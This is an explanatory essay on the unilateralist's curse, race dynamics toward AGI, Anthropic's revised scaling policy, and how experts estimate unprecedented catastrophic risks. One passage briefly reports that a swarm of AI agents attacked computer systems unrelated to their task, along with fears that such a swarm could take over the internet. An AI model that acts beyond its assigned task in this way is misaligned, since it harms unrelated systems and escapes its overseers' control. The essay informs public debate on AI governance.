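Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity": anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. One way is to pool evidence first and see whether the disagreement goes away. That may not work when the evidence is itself dangerous to share, as with the virus recipe.

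Another way is to correct one's own estimate. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the prize is worth, so sensible bidders bid less than their estimate. A scientist who favours publishing could likewise consider that being the only one in favour would mean 19 competent colleagues had looked at the question and said no. In the paper's worked example, a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero. With two possible actors the estimate should exceed 0.54, and with four it should exceed 1, which is as large as a typical error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, therefore calls it a mistake to think that the curse affects every kind of agent. But few people can do this calculation for a real decision, as Bostrom and colleagues concede.

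Their third, simpler suggestion is to "comply in action, defy in thought". The dissenter keeps their opinion but lets the group decide, through existing rules or a vote. If the 20 laboratories voted and abided by the majority, the chance of wrongly publishing would drop from 64 percent to less than one in a billion, again assuming independent errors.

The same arithmetic shows that deferring to the group can block a good action when the dissenter is right. Suppose that publishing something would do good, but each of 20 people has only a 10 percent chance of seeing this. There is an 88 percent chance that somebody publishes if they act alone, but almost no chance if they vote. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with the same security clearance presumably thought that leaking them was wrong.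 If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those colleagues and followed the result, the papers would have stayed secret.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the mavericks who were right better than the ones who were wrong, and that a vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have backed Ellsberg. They add that people in earlier centuries deferred so much to authority that the curse may have been a useful corrective, whereas science now rewards independence. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, from the same online community, directly challenges their argument. Neither side has counted the cases, so we can't tell from history who is right. The case for deference looks strongest for irreversible physical acts, such as releasing an organism, and weakest for warnings, because people can usually check a false alarm and dismiss it, but if a warning is suppressed, there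 may be nobody looking for the danger.

A poll of everyone able to carry out a project leaves out the people the project would affect. It also leaves out those who never acquired the means because they thought the project was a bad idea, which biases the result towards going ahead.

### Private companies and the stratosphere

Bostrom and colleagues imagined 20 countries, each able to cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead, and the global average temperature falls by almost 1 degree.

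Private companies have since become possible actors too. In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons carrying small amounts of sulphur dioxide over the Mexican state of Baja California without first asking Mexico's government. It has sold "cooling credits" to pay for more flights. In January 2023 Mexico announced it would ban such experiments. Stardust Solutions, a much better funded company with Israeli founders, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particles, although it has said governments should decide whether to use them.

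The balloons were far too small to affect the climate, but they are an example of a company acting on its own judgement when everyone shares the atmosphere. Companies also fit the model less well than Bostrom's altruists, because a business that sells cooling has a financial reason to read the evidence favourably. If that bias raised the error rate of each of 20 actors from 5 to 10 percent, the chance that at least one would wrongly go ahead would rise from 64 to 88 percent. A national ban helps only within that country, and a company can move to whichever country is most permissive.

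Cooling the planet noticeably would take many flights over a long period, so other people would have more time to notice and object than with a virus recipe. The curse is milder when others can undo the act. Here they could do so fairly safely at the start, but less safely once the particles were masking a lot of warming, because stopping suddenly would bring that warming back quickly.

### Why the size of the disaster can drop out of a race

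In a race, developers can have reason to go ahead even when they all judge the risk correctly. Suppose two developers are working on the same powerful technology. The first to deploy it wins a prize worth V, unless the technology causes a disaster, which happens with probability p and does harm D to each of them. Going first is worth (1 − p)V − pD on average. A developer that holds back while the other goes ahead gets no prize but faces the same risk of disaster, so holding back is worth −pD. Going first is therefore better by (1 − p)V, however large D is.

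With a prize of $100 billion, a 20 percent chance of disaster and a loss of $1 trillion each, the figures are as follows.

| | If the rival will go ahead anyway | If the rival will hold back too |
|---|---|---|
| Go first | −$120 billion | −$120 billion |
| Hold back | −$200 billion | $0 |

In the first column, the developer does $80 billion better by going first, even though it expects a heavy loss. If the disaster were ten times worse, both figures in that column would be much worse, but the gap would still be $80 billion.

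Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works this out more fully. Tan applies the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of human mental work. The leader also pays an investment cost I, the follower gets a share S of the prize, and the chance of disaster falls the longer both sides spend on safety research before anyone deploys. Setting the leader's expected payoff equal to the follower's gives the prize at which someone will deploy:

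V = I ÷ [(1 − 2S)(1 − p)]

The size of the disaster, D, again cancels out of the developers' decision. If the investment costs $20 billion and the follower gets nothing, the developers in the example will deploy for any prize above $25 billion. But a developer that counted its own expected loss from disaster would need a prize of $275 billion to break even. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region", because rational players deploy there even though they expect to lose. Doubling the size of the disaster widens the region by raising the upper figure to $525 billion, but it doesn't deter the developers because the lower figure stays at $25 billion.

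In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits avoids the disaster if its rival also waits, so D counts fully against striking first. Waiting gives no protection in Tan's race because the rival goes ahead.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. Making the leader privately liable brings D back into the comparison, though the full amount would exceed what any company or country could post as collateral. Sharing the prize reduces the rush to be first. In the example, the follower would need about 48 percent of the prize for deployment to be delayed until the two players' combined benefits outweighed their combined losses. This standard leaves out harm to everyone else, so it is lenient if the players are companies.

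### When the disaster counts again

The right-hand column of the table shows how fragile the result is. If each developer believes the other will hold back, neither wants to start, because going first costs $120 billion and waiting costs nothing. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached this conclusion in 2025 with a model of two players who decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. Once the expected loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first, neither player gains by breaking mutual restraint. Tan's players, by contrast, are already racing, and each assumes the other will accelerate.

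So the two results are compatible, and they differ in what each player expects of the other. The timing of an agreement and the means of checking it therefore both matter. In Tan's account, reliable monitoring eases the pressure to race as long as it shows that the rival is far from deploying. It can have the opposite effect late in the race, because a laggard who sees that the leader is about to win may rush out an unsafe system.

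In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the assumption that the rival will race regardless. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and argue that countries can influence each other through cooperation and careful deterrence. They also doubt that the winner would completely dominate everyone else. If it did not, S would be larger than zero. They wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, but that is harder to defend about companies in late 2026, when their own staff describe intense pressure not to slow down.

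D also no longer cancels out when one developer's restraint changes the total risk. Suppose a developer holds back and its rival, under less pressure, does more testing, which lowers the chance of disaster from p to q. Holding back is now worth −qD, and the advantage of going first shrinks to (1 − p)V − (p − q)D. With the figures above, holding back is better if the rival's risk falls from 20 percent to below 12 percent. If D were ten times as large, a fall to just below 19.2 percent would be enough, so a large potential disaster is a strong reason for restraint when restraint lowers the risk.

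The same term can have the opposite effect. A developer that thinks itself safer than its rival expects the risk to rise if it holds back, and Tan shows that this belief makes it hurry. If the developer in the example put its own risk at 19 percent and its rival's at 20, it would deploy for a prize of about $12 billion rather than $25 billion. If it put its own risk at 18 percent, it would deploy even with no prize. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap" and finds the reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, though they cannot all be running the safest company.

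### What Anthropic promised, and what it changed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first company to publish a policy of this kind on catastrophic risk from AI. The 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) set out AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. A model would reach the third level if, for example, access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. Higher levels required stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to pause making its models more capable, or to delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the requirements of the relevant level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this promise as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

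In a footnote, Anthropic also rejected the race with other companies as an excuse, writing that if their language models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the research group GovAI, that the promise was never quite unconditional. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception considerably. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

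On 24 February 2026 Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this scenario had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that they saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

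In terms of the simple model, Anthropic was claiming that the total risk would rise if it held back. That may be true, but every developer in the saviour's trap believes the same about itself, and Anthropic is poorly placed to judge how its safety compares with its rivals'.

In an accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Governments had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to provide some of the protection that the higher levels called for, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

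The post also contains the best evidence that acting alone can achieve something, because restraint does seem to spread when it costs little. Anthropic introduced the third level's safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. By 2026 eleven other companies had done so, according to Williams and Freund, and the frameworks had served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

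Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and replaced the old promise with a promise to publish a list of non-binding safety goals, and a risk report every three to six months. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also commits the company to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or if all its close competitors can show that they have contained the danger and Anthropic cannot yet match them. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it makes no firm promise for the case in Tan's model, where a careless rival is close behind.

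Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's new policy but changed their minds after studying it more closely. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They thought an actual pause would have been a costly signal that could have moved governments to act, while a risk report admitting to high risk would not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that Anthropic would still be assessing itself, since outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. If collective action was the problem, they argued, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

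In the policy's defence, they noted that a company that must pause when it reaches a threshold has a reason not to admit reaching it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred honesty about this to a promise it would not keep. This is a fair defence of the new wording, but it also implies that the old promise could not have been relied on when it mattered most.

### Companies that ask for limits

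If any developer that stops alone would fall too far behind its competitors, sensible developers should ask for rules that bind everyone. Many did so in the second half of 2026.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They noted that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development. They were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

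On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. One reason was that AI had started to speed up its own development. The other was a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

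Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, then developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and then governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that the second would need government help, partly because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

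The swarm incident is a small test of Tan's model, which predicts that a "warning shot", a disaster that stops short of catastrophe, will not slow the race. The incident changed what at least one chief executive said in public, but the only step Amodei was ready to take without the others was to let inspectors in. Inspections make a later agreement easier to verify, but do not by themselves slow the race.

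Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), a widely read AI blogger, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* to Anthropic's whole strategy of leading the industry so that others will copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz argues that this gives Anthropic's rivals a reason to race towards superintelligence as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but says that other companies take much more interest in a safety practice once they learn that they have lost recruits because of it. Both effects are probably real, but nobody has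 measured which is larger.

On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* on 2 December that by the end of November there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. On 30 November several companies renewed their appeals within hours of each other. Amodei suggested independent audits, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, and a legal power for governments to stop a model's training or release. He thought only a law could make every company comply. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

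David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". The phrase normally means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. Sacks meant that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits and evaluators, while the many businesses that adapt small models cannot. This is a reasonable objection to rules that apply to everyone, but a weaker one to rules for the few developers at the frontier, and Anthropic's own policy is to recommend sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A compulsory pause between models would most restrict the companies that build the most capable ones. Still, the leading company may gain if a limit on the pace of development stops its rivals from catching up. A developer's public appeal for rules is therefore little evidence of its motive, since it would make the same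 appeal whether it was sincere or calculating.

The sacrifices companies make are better evidence. VandeHei and Allen reported that Amodei confirmed Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. That counts against the claim that competition makes all restraint impossible. Even Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term, though at other times it does not. But a six-week delay is modest, and shorter than the pause of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose.

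## How far can experts judge a disaster that has never happened?

A company deciding how long to delay a dangerous product and a government setting a fee on AI training both need some idea of how likely a disaster is. They usually ask experts. Experts can estimate the risk of common accidents by counting past cases, but for a disaster that has never happened they have to calculate from theory or rely on judgement.

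### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a team of physicists calculates that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), that is the chance of disaster only if the team's argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. The rules of probability then give:

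P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". The team has supplied only P(X | A). Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The total is then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The corrected risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the team's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The correction matters only for very small risks. If the team had calculated a risk of 10 percent, the same chance of a flaw would barely change it.

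One in a thousand is, if anything, too low a figure for the chance that the physicists' argument has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The physicists' arithmetic may be wrong, their model may leave something out, or the background theory may be wrong, as it was when Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactivity.

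The hardest term to estimate is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. A bad argument for safety does not make a thing dangerous. Ord and colleagues accept that dropping a pencil would be harmless even if somebody botched the proof of its safety, since there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to end the world. The second "one in a thousand" is therefore a judgement about how plausible the danger was before anyone did the calculation. Someone who puts it at one in a billion can ignore the correction, but has to defend that number without using the argument that might be flawed.

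Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that their reasoning was wrong and the physicists' figure should be kept, the estimate would rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe what followed. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of this was very low. Robert Oppenheimer discussed the risk with Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, and they agreed that only further experiments could settle the question.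 Yet when the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the case for safety in a classified report the next year. A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy as X-rays, which escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them. The three estimated the fusion rate from the size of the nitrogen nucleus and found that the losses always exceeded the gains. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the real rate. The physicists had understood the mechanism correctly, and their estimate was cautious because the real rate was lower than they had assumed.

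The best-known number from this episode has much weaker support. In a magazine interview published in 1959, Compton reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculation put it slightly lower. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) wrote in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that he could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a figure. The 1946 report contains no probability at all. When Kent enquired in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

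About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing them all meant an expected loss of nearly 7,000 lives. Compton apparently thought that risk was close to the limit of what was acceptable in wartime.

Konopinski and colleagues were more careful. They noted a remote possibility that the air could burn in a more complicated way than the one they had analysed, and they called for further work. In terms of the formula, they acknowledged that P(not A) was above zero but did not give it a value.

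### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but it reached 15. Their model had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7, an ingredient of the fuel. That reaction supplied most of the energy, according to Ord and colleagues. Fallout overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. It also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The designers were leading specialists in a well-understood science, and they knew that the stakes were high.

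The designers' best estimate of the yield was wrong by a factor of two, but the actual yield did not exceed the upper limit they had given before the test. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, a history published by a US defence agency, report that the scientists running the test had asked for both figures. The designers replied by radiotelegram on 18 February, giving 15 megatons as a yield "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, allowed for even more than that when deciding how far away to keep aircraft, and this may have saved lives.

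Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that the islanders would have been in trouble even if the bomb had performed as predicted. Another bomb in the same series yielded 7 megatons, and its cloud still rose to 94,000 feet and spread 45 miles across within ten minutes. At a midnight briefing before Castle Bravo, the commanders discussed the inhabited atoll of Rongelap. They decided that no fallout should reach it because the winds would take too long to carry debris there, but fallout arrived within hours.

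If this account is right, the error that hurt people was in the fallout forecast, which left too little margin for error. One author worked at Los Alamos and the other for the defence agency, so they had some reason to favour a version that doesn't blame the bomb's designers. But the telegram was written at the time, and the measurements of the other cloud don't depend on anyone's memory.

### Strangelets at Brookhaven

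The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before it started up, newspapers began discussing whether it could destroy the Earth. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, the physicist Frank Wilczek seems to have started the controversy by accident. While trying to calm fears about black holes, he mentioned strangelets, hypothetical specks of matter that contain "strange" quarks as well as the ordinary kinds. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it might pull in atomic nuclei, convert them into more strange matter and keep growing until it had consumed the planet.

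Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review the danger. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* lists four conditions that would all have to hold for a disaster to happen: large strangelets would have to be stable, medium-sized ones would have to last long enough to grow, their charge would have to be negative, and the collider would have to be able to make them. Physicists can investigate each condition separately. The reviewers concluded that theory "firmly excluded" a catastrophe, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts. Dedicated searches at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found no strangelets, according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008).

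The reviewers also pointed out that cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, sometimes with more energy than any collider can reach. If such collisions could set off a runaway reaction, the Moon would probably be gone. Separately, physicists at CERN made a similar argument from the number of stars that explode, and calculated that the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million.

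Kent multiplied these limits by the world's population, then about 6 billion. A limit of 2 in 100 million allows an expected loss of up to 120 lives. The Brookhaven team's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. An earlier version of their paper had put that limit at 1 in 10,000 and described it as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN group had written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. A steady chance of 2 in 100 million per decade would build up to about 63 percent over those 50 million decades, so their result did not rule out a high probability that RHIC would destroy the Earth in that time.

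These figures are upper limits on the risk, and the true risk may have been zero. Kent did not dispute the theoretical arguments, which physicists generally found convincing, but objected that the reviewers had presented weak upper limits as proof of safety. The Brookhaven team removed the reassuring phrases after Kent's criticism. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiments partly because of the first version. The laboratory's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

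Posner, who also discussed the collider in 2004, put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. At that figure, the CERN group's upper bound on the probability of disaster gives an expected loss of at most $12 million, while the Brookhaven team's most cautious bound gives at most $6 billion. A physics laboratory might reasonably accept the smaller expected loss for the sake of its research, but the larger one would be very hard to justify.

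RHIC had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another flaw. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would find their own planet intact whether such disasters were common or rare. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the date of the Earth's formation. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on ones that formed early in the history of the universe, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected upper limit on the risk was less than one in a trillion per year. This was lower than the old limit, so correcting the flaw did not reveal a greater danger, but the original reviewers had missed it. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the CERN group's argument. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3 percent, far higher than the risk the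 argument was meant to measure.

### Black holes and layers of argument

Safety reviews can improve. By 2008 CERN was about to start its own, more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and the main worry was that it might create tiny black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano replied with three arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and then the Earth would long ago have trapped, and survived, similar ones made by cosmic rays. If they were stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter or grow so fast that similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

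Suppose two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is one in a million. If one in ten flaws in the first argument also affects the second, perhaps because both rely on the same theory, the chance is one in 10,000. That is a hundred times higher than if the flaws were independent, but still ten times lower than for a single argument.

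Ord and colleagues praised the LHC review but did not think it should settle the question. For illustration, they assumed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety case was unsound. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster if the case was unsound would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and nobody had argued for a figure that low. This was a fair criticism of the review, but it seems a weaker reason to delay the LHC, because black holes that neither evaporate nor hold a charge were already improbable before anyone wrote a safety report.

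Mangano went further in a talk at Oxford, where he spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that a figure like this lacks robustness, because the chance that it is wrong is much greater than the figure itself. It is hard to imagine any human argument that could justify it, since people make mistakes far more often than once in 10^40 attempts.

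### 169 forecasters and four months of argument

Nobody can calculate the chance of an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster from the laws of physics, so researchers ask people to estimate it. The most ambitious attempt so far was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants. One was made up of experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the other of "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events a year or two ahead.

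*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation among 169 forecasters, who worked alone at first and later in teams that mixed the two groups. The tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's accuracy.

The median expert's final estimate was a 20 percent chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median superforecaster's was 9 percent. Their estimates for human extinction were 6 percent and 1 percent. The groups differed most over AI, where the experts gave a 3 percent chance of extinction and the superforecasters about 0.4 percent. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explained that the organisers had hoped to reach agreement by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at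 prediction, but the two groups still disagreed.

One reason the disagreement lasted is that the participants could exchange arguments but could not find out who was right. Another is that people who start far apart can agree on how strong each new piece of evidence is and still stay far apart. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent and a worried expert puts it at 20 percent. Both then read a report that is twice as likely to appear if disaster is coming as if it is not. If they reason correctly, the sceptic moves to about 2 percent and the expert to about 33. To reach the expert's original 20 percent, the sceptic would need evidence that is about 25 times as likely to appear if disaster is coming, and few arguments about the year 2100 are that strong.

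A track record might have settled the matter, and the organisers now have the start of one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI, which reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given that an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Both were too hopeful about green technology. The median expert expected machines to be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, about sixty times the real amount.

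The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. So people who expect catastrophe have not proved to be better or worse forecasters than people who don't.

Waiting longer won't help much with judging the rarest dangers. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of some disaster at 1 in 1,000 a year and another at 1 in 100,000. The first would give 30 years without the disaster a 97 percent chance, and the second would give it a 99.97 percent chance. Their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, but 30 years without the disaster would hardly favour either one.

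### What AI experts expect

The same institute now runs a three-year survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Anyone who consults only one expert, even one who is open about their own uncertainty, will therefore miss about half of the uncertainty in the field.

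In May and June 2026 the panel considered AI catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two cases. In the slow case, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

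| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel also considered much smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. That was close to the median superforecaster's 70 percent and well above the public's 35 percent.

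A different survey, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), produced much more alarming figures. The researchers questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual. The highest figure, 21.5 percent, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. The experts still put all 24 above 5 percent when they assumed practical countermeasures were in place.

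A lower threshold for catastrophe explains part of the difference. In this survey a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, whereas a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. The survey also reported averages, which a few very high estimates can raise. If nine experts say 1 percent and one says 91 percent, the average is 10 percent but the median is 1 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that respondents may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

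But the lower threshold does not explain the whole difference. The 2026 panel gave a 62 percent chance of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it came by then, would come by 2031. Together, these make the chance by 2031 roughly 15 percent. The Delphi experts gave higher figures to at least two single risks, dangerous capabilities and unsafe racing between developers or states (16.6 percent), over about the same period and with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. These estimates, made by two large groups of experts within a year of each other, are hard to reconcile.

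The wording of the questions can mislead the researchers too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of AI progress. *Introducing LEAP* first reported their answers as if they were probabilities of that progress, and the institute corrected this after readers spotted the mistake.

Experts may be better at judging how much one development would change a risk. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Nobody can check either figure, but the fivefold increase gives a government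 a reason to watch for that ability, even if both figures are several times too high.

### Who would do better?

People usually defend relying on experts by saying that somebody has to judge the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster before the launch without large statistical trials to support them. Risk managers often have only imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative opinions. They still have to use these probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options they must weigh.

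The tournament supports this up to a point. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a typical member of the educated public would have ranked around the third percentile among the participants. Taking the median of many forecasts also improved on a typical individual by about the gap between the 50th and 84th percentiles. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change and assuming that current trends would continue.

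Those rules are no use for predicting a catastrophe, though, because a rule that always predicts "no change" will have an excellent record until the year of the disaster. Foreseeing a new danger takes experts like Bethe or the Brookhaven reviewers, who understand how it would work. They could say what a runaway reaction would require and check whether those conditions held. Where nobody can trace the mechanism as fully, as with AI, experts can still say which developments would increase the danger, but their probability estimates deserve much less trust.

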